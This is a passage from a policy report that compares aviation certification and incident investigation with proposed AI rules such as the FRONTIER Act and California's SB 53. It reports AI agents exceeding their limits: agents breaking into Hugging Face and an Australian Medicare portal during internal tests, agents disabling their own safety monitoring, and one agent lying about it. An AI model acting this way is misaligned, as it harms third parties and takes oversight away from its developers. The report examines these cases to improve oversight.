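This time the FAA did not wait for public comments before acting. Alaska had grounded its 65 MAX 9s overnight, then cleared 18 of them the next day because their recent heavy maintenance had included a thorough check of the plugs, according to an airline statement reproduced by Flightradar24. The same day, 6 January, the FAA sent an emergency directive to every known American owner and operator, and Alaska withdrew the 18 again. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), covered 144 American aircraft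 and prohibited each from flying until its operator had inspected it and corrected any fault by a method the FAA had approved. Operators could get special permits to move the aircraft, but only on unpressurised flights.

Settling on an inspection method took longer than grounding the fleet. The FAA approved Boeing's first set of instructions on 8 January, but its *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* replaced that approval entirely on 24 January. By then Boeing had revised the instructions several times, and airlines that had used the previous version had to carry out further inspections. They also had to report their findings to Boeing. Alaska resumed passenger flights with the MAX 9 on 26 January. The FAA had estimated that the inspection would take at most eight hours' labour, or $680, per aircraft, so the main cost to airlines was three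 weeks of idle aircraft.

The inspections returned each plug to its approved design, but changing that design takes much longer. Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems set out to add a backup that would hold the plug even without bolts, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the FAA was unlikely to certify it before 2026. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the NTSB recommended also fitting the new design to aircraft already in service.

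The FAA also used its power over manufacturing to cap 737 production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. It could have acted earlier. The NTSB found that the agency had been ineffective in making Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" faults in how the company handled removed parts.

### Bolts and filters

A computer can copy a model's weights exactly, and a regulator can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model on a company's servers is the one it tested. Errors like Boeing's are therefore unlikely in the weights. But customers also depend on the filters, monitoring and hidden instructions around the model. A developer might test a model with a filter and then leave the filter off for one group of customers. An AI production certificate should cover the people and software that control those settings, including who can switch a safeguard off and what record they must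 leave.

*Certified Safe* proposes routine inspections of this kind. The regulator would check that the safety measures used to win approval were still in place, and could fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate. The instructions for continued safety would also require periodic tests after release, using the latest techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, because a model can become more dangerous as those techniques improve, even if its developer changes nothing.

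Repairs should be quicker for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can correct it once for every customer or restore an earlier version within hours. Confirming that the repair has worked is harder. A mechanic can see a bolt, but a model retrained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer a reworded one, and the retraining may alter its behaviour elsewhere. An AI directive would probably stall over what counts as an adequate fix, as the FAA's did.

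### When a changed aircraft needs approval again

Under American rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can make minor changes under a procedure the FAA has accepted, but the agency must approve the technical data for a major one. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine nearly the whole design, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

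The changed-product rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, determines which edition of the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet. In principle this is the current edition, but the manufacturer can keep to an older one if the change is not significant, in areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must judge each change together with earlier relevant ones, so a manufacturer cannot keep a large redesign from counting as significant by dividing it into small steps.

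These exceptions save much repeated work, but they also give companies an incentive to revise an old design instead of starting again. Boeing certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. The FAA accepted that a modern crew-alerting system would be impractical on the MAX, so the plane kept an older one. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to present a new model as an update to one that had already passed.

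### What counts as a change to a model?

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. It gives three examples: enabling customers to fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing weights, and adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a report on the modified model, including any risk assessments, before or when it releases the model. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write more exact criteria.

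Those criteria would matter a lot, because the definition is circular. A developer has to report a change that calls for a risk assessment, but it may not know whether a change needs one until it has assessed the risk. The FAA's test for a major change is also somewhat vague, but engineers can weigh a part or calculate its strength.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer would compare each new model with its earlier ones. It would publish a system card when it gave general access to a model that, in any of the four main risk areas, was materially more capable than anything it had deployed before or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

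| Change | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Covered if the result is a "new" model, a term the bill does not define | Covered if the model becomes materially more capable in a risk area |
| The developer weakens a safeguard | Not named, but covered if the change is significant and calls for a risk assessment | Covered if the safeguards are materially weaker than on a comparable earlier model |
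| The model gains tools or starts acting as an agent | Covered as a new feature if it calls for a risk assessment | Covered if the release is materially more capable in a risk area |
| The developer publishes the weights | Named as an example | Not named, but probably covered as a loss of safeguards |
| Outsiders find a way to get more from an unchanged model | No new report from the developer, but its outside evaluator must report if an earlier finding no longer holds | No new system card, but the next six-monthly risk report should cover it |

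Anthropic's triggers are clearer, and they spare a developer from writing a new report for every small or weak model. But a developer could release ten models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and never publish a system card. The FAA's duty to consider earlier changes together would close this gap. Each new AI model should be compared with the last one that was fully assessed, however many releases came in between.

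Neither draft deals very well with agents. Suppose a developer tests a model as a chatbot, assuming that a person will read each answer before acting on it. The developer then lets the same model run for two days with a company's passwords. The weights have not changed, and the model may score the same on a test of biology or hacking, but a person no longer checks each answer. The changed-product rule includes a useful test for this case, which is whether the assumptions behind the original approval still hold. A regulator could require developers to list those assumptions on the certificate, such as how long the model may work unsupervised, and reassess the model when one of them fails.

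### Four models in five weeks

*Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that a developer released a new generation of models every one to two years. In 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals. The FAA took more than five years to certify the 737 MAX. If Google kept releasing models at its 2026 pace, even a 90-day review would leave about ten of them waiting for approval at once.

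Models in the same family may have much in common, so a regulator could examine the first in full and test the others mainly for differences. Salvador suggests something similar for a model already in use. The developer would notify the regulator before fine-tuning it to fix a problem and, if the change was large enough, repeat a representative sample of the tests while customers kept using it. Many tests are expensive to design but cheap to rerun, which gives AI testing an advantage over flight testing.

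A review would still have to take weeks rather than years. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reported.

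An alternative to approving each model is to approve the developer's process, which medical regulators have tried. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration began a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, to see whether it could vet a software developer's methods and then review its products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need a new law. That December, Congress passed a narrower measure that lets a company submit a plan for future changes along with its medical device. If the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

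The FRONTIER Act mostly follows the first approach, because its licensed evaluators would judge the developer and no model would need approval before release. A developer releasing models as quickly as Google did in the autumn could release about 20 between two of the evaluators' six-monthly reports.

Process approval suits a factory because a good factory builds the same aircraft every time. An AI laboratory tries to make each major model more capable than the last, so its record with earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one. The door plug also shows that workers may not follow an approved process. For these reasons, the medical-device plan looks like the better precedent. A developer could agree in advance on a range of capabilities and a set of safeguards, then release models within those limits after a short check. Salvador's forecasts could help set the range. A model that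 exceeded its forecast or lost one of the agreed safeguards would go back for a full review.

### Models that nobody outside has approved

A prototype aircraft flying on an experimental certificate cannot carry paying passengers, so it is of little use to its manufacturer except for testing. But an AI model can be useful to its developer before it is released. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. A new model could be used for the same work long before customers have access to it.

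In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of hacking ability and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill would apparently meet neither condition.

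The FRONTIER Act covers more internal use. The largest developers' evaluators would have to consider it, and large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. But the bill's public report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access. In three months a company could finish a model, use it internally and replace it. Anthropic's framework would include an internal model in the six-monthly risk report if it was substantially riskier than the released ones, but that report could also come too late. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed to add rules on containing models to the bill.

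Enforcement would be difficult even with better rules. *Certified Safe* rates secret training as a shallow problem but unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, as a deep one. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and from outside it looks like any other use of a data centre. An internal-use permit, modelled on the experimental certificate, could at least state which networks and tools the model may reach. Inspectors or embedded evaluators could then check the company's logs against the permit.

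Published weights are harder to ground because the developer permanently loses control of them. The FAA could ground 144 aircraft because it knew who owned them, and it is hard to operate an airliner without mechanics and airports noticing. Nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on it. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

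Control therefore has to come before the weights are published. Salvador suggests that testers fine-tune a model if its developer plans to publish the weights, since users will be able to do the same. A regulator could also require several months of use on the developer's own servers first, while a recall is still possible. Both would reduce the risk, but neither would help if someone discovered a new danger a year after publication. A regulator should therefore demand much stronger evidence for publication than for hosted access.

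### Grounding a model

The FAA acted within a day of the door-plug failure, in which nobody died. In March 2019 it took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, and by then China, the European Union and others had already done so. The FAA had ample legal powers both times, so a law that allows grounding cannot ensure that officials order it promptly.

According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of an AI model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be narrow, such as stopping one kind of use or requiring a particular safeguard, much as the FAA still allowed unpressurised flights. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

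The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger was too immediate. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding with supporting facts. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

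Several rules would limit abuse. The Secretary would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would also have to notify congressional committees of every order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. A developer could apply to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. No other federal official, including the President, could use another route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, as Rep. Trahan's office (2026) also notes in its summary.

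These protections have two weak points. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore stop its model for 45 days and then let the order lapse without defending it before a judge. Forty-five days is slightly longer than the six-week delay Amodei called very substantial. The hearing would offer some protection, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

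The other weakness is the limited role of experts. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. A technical assessment would be required only for a final order, and only if the Secretary had already published methods relevant to the finding. A Secretary who published none could therefore avoid the assessment.

One good reason to keep judges out at first is that a court might suspend an order while a model was helping someone carry out an attack. As one option, Anthropic suggests a compromise in which the government could act immediately against an imminent danger, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This rule would reduce safety only slightly if the period was long enough for a judge to hear the evidence.

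The bill has a larger gap for faults that are not emergencies. Most airworthiness directives deal with ordinary faults, such as a part that may crack after several thousand flights, and give airlines time to repair them. If an evaluator found a comparable weakness in an AI developer's safeguards, the bill would penalise the developer for failing to respond, but it does not clearly require the developer to fix the weakness. The Under Secretary's regulations might add that requirement, but otherwise the government would have to wait until the danger was imminent.

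Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed evaluators, called this a priority for improvement on the day the bill appeared. On 19 November Representative Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such an order would be the closest AI equivalent of an ordinary airworthiness directive. Trahan had not yet published the text that would show how serious a fault must be to trigger an order and how long a developer would have to fix it.

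## Incident reporting and accident investigation

The FAA can order a repair only for a fault it knows about. It learns of faults through mandatory reports from companies, NTSB investigations, and confidential reports to NASA.

### What companies must report

A manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect in its product has caused one of 13 kinds of event. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes an engine failure, a fire caused by faulty equipment and the loss of more than one hydraulic system. The manufacturer must also report a defect in a product that has left the factory if the defect could cause such an event, even if it hasn't yet.

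The FAA's *Service difficulty reports* rule requires airlines to report 17 kinds of failure found in service, plus anything else they think may endanger an aircraft, within 96 hours after each day's operations. If some of the information is missing, an airline must still send what it has and add the rest later.

Operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident, meaning a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. They must also immediately report certain serious incidents, even if nobody was hurt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* includes among these an airliner landing on a taxiway, relying on its last working hydraulic system, or having to obey an automatic warning to avoid a collision. The operator must preserve the flight recorders and all related records for the investigators.

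### Admitting a mistake to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

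The FAA started what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following spring. It soon asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that the FAA's power to punish people would discourage them from using it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

Anyone may send in a report. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. Staff remove any other identifying details and eventually destroy the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

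The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone. It may still learn of a violation in another way, for instance from radar records, and then the returned strip becomes valuable. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
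- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who misreads an altitude can report it to NASA and keep flying, but reporting does not protect a pilot who flew drunk. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

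NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first. Its annual total was 90,100 in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel, and was back up to 106,087 in 2023. Monthly totals now generally exceed 10,000. NASA cannot fix the reported problems itself, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

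These totals cannot measure how dangerous flying is, because a rise may only mean that more people are willing to report. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for the system rests mainly on examples such as the Dulles crash, in which a crew died from a hazard that another crew already knew about.

### Investigation without blame

Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB does not try to determine blame or legal liability. Its investigators can nevertheless enter the accident site, take the wreckage, copy any relevant record and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. They alone decide how and when the evidence is tested.

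The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only a few hundred staff, so it borrows experts from the companies involved. Boeing engineers may help examine a crashed Boeing, for example, but the company cannot send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants. These experts check the factual reports and may propose findings. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. A company that reviews its own conduct during the investigation must share its findings with the board.

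The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* warned in 2016 that companies could still try to influence an investigation, and that even the appearance of influence could damage the board's credibility. But the board would struggle without the companies' help, since often only the manufacturer fully understands the design. An investigator of AI accidents would depend on the developer even more.

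The overview *National Transportation Safety Board (USA) (NTSB)* notes that federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages. Courts do admit the separate factual reports, so a victim's family can use what investigators found but not the board's opinion of what caused the crash.

Transportation Department agencies, including the FAA, must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days but may refuse to follow them. By 2016, about 82 per cent of recommendations had led to action that the board considered acceptable, although some took a very long time. For example, the board began urging railways around 1970 to install equipment that automatically stops a train when its driver makes a mistake. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people.

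### What made flying safer?

Worldwide, an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, by the aviation researcher James Higgins, puts the risk on US airlines lower still, at less than one in 98 million, though that figure appears to predate the January 2025 collision over Washington.

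The best-known claim is that the improvement came from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in 1997. Matthews (2007), in *A Stellar CAST*, traces its target to a White House commission that, after several crashes, called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. CAST's members pool crew reports and flight recorder data, look for patterns that precede accidents, and agree on remedies. For instance, if many aircraft approach one runway too fast, analysts can spot the trend before a crash. Higgins adds that the airlines agreed early on not to compete over safety.

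Airlines adopt the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified, and may watch it more closely if it has not. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008.

Sources disagree about how much of that fall CAST caused. The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, credits the team's measures with all of it. A lessons-learned document from the road-safety agency NHTSA (2016) more plausibly credits CAST together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Fatal airline crashes are also so rare that the choice of dates can substantially change the size of the fall. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo,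 New York, killing 50 people.

Certification's contribution to airline safety is even harder to isolate. American airliners have needed type certificates since the 1920s, so there is no group of uncertified airliners to compare them with. Over the same decades, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained crews in simulators, and installed devices that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Some of those improvements came from certification standards, while others came from accident investigations or competition between manufacturers.

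In Barnett's figures for 2018–22, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were more than 30 times as likely to die on a flight as those in the safest group. Airlines everywhere fly largely the same certified Boeing and Airbus aircraft, so most of that gap must come from maintenance, training, air traffic control and supervision. Certification may still explain why even badly run airlines seldom crash. But an AI certificate that covered only the model would probably leave much of the risk unaddressed.

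### Four sets of rules for AI incidents

American and European legislators have already copied the idea of compulsory reports. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared frontier AI rules and found that many require incident reporting. New York sets a single 72-hour deadline, while California and Europe have tiered deadlines.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
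|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
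| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
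| The FRONTIER Act, a bill | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception much as in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who ask; for imminent danger, law enforcement | Anonymised totals in an annual report to Congress and the President, starting by 2028 |

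The EU's deadlines come from the code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The act itself requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

What triggers a report matters more than the deadline for filing it, though the deadlines have attracted the most attention. In California, a developer that loses control of a model need not report it as a loss of control unless someone is hurt. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would cover a near miss. But it does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue about what the phrase means.

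### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file.

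OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than its impact did. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reported that 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's first message to the government. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, until it found the breach on 11 August during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it had begun after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It then waited another 30 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

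According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI eventually reported the intrusion by emailing a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had never detected the intrusion, and its investigation would also examine that failure.

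California's law was in force, but its plain wording did not require a report because nobody died or was injured, the agent got around an Australian server's restrictions rather than deceiving OpenAI, and the incident was far from catastrophic. New York's law would probably not require a report either once it takes effect.

The European rules probably did not apply either, because they cover models on the EU market, and this was an internal test that breached an Australian website. If a model on sale in Europe had done the same to a European ministry, OpenAI might have had five days to report it, provided the AI Office agreed that such a small breach was "serious".

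The FRONTIER Act is the best fit. An agent that breaks into a government server against its developer's wishes is out of control in the ordinary sense of the words. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report by about 14 August, almost four weeks before its email. But the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting rules don't require anyone to tell Australia.

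None of the four would clearly have required OpenAI to warn the organisation its agent had broken into. Data-breach laws are a poor substitute because they usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which in this case had not noticed the break-in. Legislators could add a short clause requiring a developer to notify the victim when it reports to the government.

A shorter deadline also wouldn't reduce the first 54 days, because all of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or its own part in it. Airline analysts look for trouble in data from ordinary flights, without waiting for a complaint. A developer could use monitoring software to search its agents' logs every day for signs of a break-in, and a regulator could require this. The FAA's rule against withholding incomplete reports would deal with the other 30 days. OpenAI could have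 sent a two-line warning on 12 August and the details later.

### OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI has also published accounts of AI misbehaviour that no law required it to disclose. ITPro noted that it released six the week before the Medicare news. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Four days later the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

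Those two incidents come close to the kind of deception that the American rules cover, but OpenAI would have to report them only if they demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is a matter of opinion, and the developer would be the first to decide. Regulators should be told when an agent switches off its own monitoring, whatever the developer thinks of the risk.

Voluntary publication is useful because other developers can learn from it, but it makes the most open company look the most dangerous. If a rival publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents behave better or whether it has not looked for problems. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish and how much to say about them. Compulsory reporting would remove much of the disadvantage of being open, provided regulators checked that companies reporting few or no incidents were looking for them.

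### Near misses, staff and a neutral agency

AI has no agreed definition of a near miss. Aviation's general definition of an incident covers anything that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". If AI developers had to report everything of that kind, they might file thousands of reports a day, since agents constantly run into restrictions and sometimes test them. The NTSB's list of serious incidents is a better model because it names events that anyone can recognise. An AI list could include an agent entering a computer system without permission, an agent disabling a monitor, and an outsider reaching the servers that hold a model's weights. It could also include any attack that got past every safeguard but one, much as airlines report having only one hydraulic system left.

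Staff who report problems also need protection. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, though not in New York's. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules help people expose an employer's wrongdoing, whereas NASA's system is meant to let people admit their own mistakes.

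An engineer who forgets to block a test agent's internet access has no licence that the government could suspend, so a promise like the FAA's would give her little protection. She is more likely to fear being fired. A reporting system for AI incidents would therefore have to forbid employers to punish an honest mistake that someone reported promptly. It should make the same exceptions as the FAA does for deliberate violations and incompetence.

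Anonymity would also be harder to protect. A report about a botched landing could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an unusual incident might identify the team as well as the company. The agency holding the reports could delay publication and combine similar cases, although that would make the lessons less useful.

The FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Under Secretary, who would also license evaluators and oversee developers. Employees could use the same confidential channel, since it is open to the public, but the Under Secretary would not have to review their reports. The FAA concluded in 1975 that people would not trust a regulator with reports of their own mistakes, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI engineers to be more trusting. Congress could leave compulsory reports with the Under Secretary and send voluntary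 ones to a body with no power to punish, such as a national laboratory or NASA, which already runs a similar system for railways.

Higgins suggests that companies, regulators and academics pool their data in an AI version of CAST, and that every AI product have a button for reporting unsafe answers. The button would produce many reports about bad advice but few about agents in internal tests, because customers never see those tests. Some pooling has begun through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which announced an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. But its members are all companies, whereas CAST includes unions and the FAA. AI developers also advertise their safety to customers, so each has a reason to keep embarrassing data from the others.

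### An investigator that can read the logs

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, in 2016. The United States has since tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into senior officials' email. But the board could not issue subpoenas, some of its members worked for technology companies, and it was part of the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

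An AI board would need a firmer legal basis than that. It would also need to see an agent's full logs, the instructions it received, the settings of the test and staff messages about it. Developers can easily delete or overwrite such records, so they should have to preserve them from the moment they suspect an incident. The FRONTIER Act's incident rules don't require this. The basic report under those rules would give the date, explain why the event qualified and state whether it involved internal use, though the Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation.

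The board's engineers might also want to rerun the model under the same conditions. AI is easier to investigate than aviation in this respect, because nobody can repeat a crash. A rerun will not always reproduce the behaviour, since a model's answers vary and the outside website may have changed. But with 1,000 reruns, the engineers could learn whether a break-in is very rare or happens one time in ten.

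### Liability and secrecy

A company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. NASA's reporting system would not protect people who report such a case, because it excludes crimes. That exclusion seldom matters for pilots, since ordinary flying errors are not crimes. Deliberately breaking into a computer is usually a crime when a person does it, but the law is much less clear when an AI agent does it against its developer's wishes. Given these risks, a lawyer would probably advise an engineer not to say anything about such an incident.

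Complete immunity would let a developer carelessly release a dangerous agent and escape the consequences by reporting the incident promptly. The NTSB's arrangement is better, because courts could exclude the investigator's conclusions but admit the facts, and victims could still sue. Legislators could also protect individual employees who report honest mistakes while leaving the company liable. The company would still have an incentive to hide incidents, so the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed the likely cost of reporting it.

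Secrecy is a more serious obstacle in AI than in aviation. A full account of how an agent got into a server could teach someone else to do it, and training details are valuable to competitors. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's consent, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in one of them. The NTSB can publish a company's confidential business information if it needs that information to support a finding, a recommendation or its statement of cause, and if it gives the company at least 10 days' notice. An AI board could have the same power but withhold details that would help an attacker and wait to publish until the victim had fixed the flaw.

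### Reporting before standards

Incident reporting and accident investigation could begin before anyone agrees how safe an AI model must be. Even before setting an acceptable failure rate, a regulator can require a report when an agent breaks into a government server. Aviation investigators were examining crashes long before the FAA had a numerical limit on failures, and that limit was based on the accident record.

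AI incident reports could build a similar record, though it would be less useful at first. A count of break-ins means little without knowing how many agents were running and how much freedom they had, so developers should report that too. Some lessons will stop applying when a developer replaces the model, but others should last longer, such as the danger of giving a test agent open internet access without the usual safeguards.

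Aviation also learned from disasters. Higgins estimates that civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people, and many safety devices exist because of particular crashes. Nobody should plan to learn about engineered pathogens that way, so AI regulators will have to rely much more on near misses. The Medicare breach was a fairly good one to learn from, because it was harmless and OpenAI still had the logs. If the company had noticed it in June, it would have had a warning several weeks before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

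## Whether voluntary certification forestalls binding rules

AI developers can submit to outside checks before a law requires it, and several already give evaluators access and publish safety reports. Critics fear that legislators will treat such voluntary schemes as a reason to do nothing, while supporters expect the schemes to show legislators what to require. A scheme could replace a binding rule that would otherwise have passed, delay it, or prepare for it by making it more likely, earlier or better. Telling these outcomes apart depends on judging what legislators would have done without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

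No AI developer yet holds anything like a type certificate. The evidence therefore comes from looser promises, reviews and audits, and from other industries.

### How a scheme helps or hurts the case for a law

Legislators tend to act on a dangerous technology soon after something has gone wrong. A voluntary certification scheme announced then can calm the public, and by the time anyone knows whether it works, Congress may have turned to other issues. The scheme also gives opponents of a bill a respectable argument that the law would duplicate what responsible companies already do. Even if a law does pass, the scheme may have determined what it requires. Companies usually base a voluntary standard on their existing practice, so few of them will oppose a bill that copies it, but the bill may change very little.

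A voluntary scheme can also remove practical obstacles to a law. Evaluators gain experience, test methods improve, and companies find out what the tests cost, which makes it harder to claim that testing is impossible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin only after the government had licensed one, and organisations with years of voluntary work could qualify sooner.

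Companies that take part in voluntary certification may start to want a law. A developer that pays for thorough evaluation, and holds back models until it is finished, risks losing business to one that does neither. The reasons Innes and Sam (2008) list for why a company might cut pollution voluntarily include discouraging environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards and bringing about tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs.

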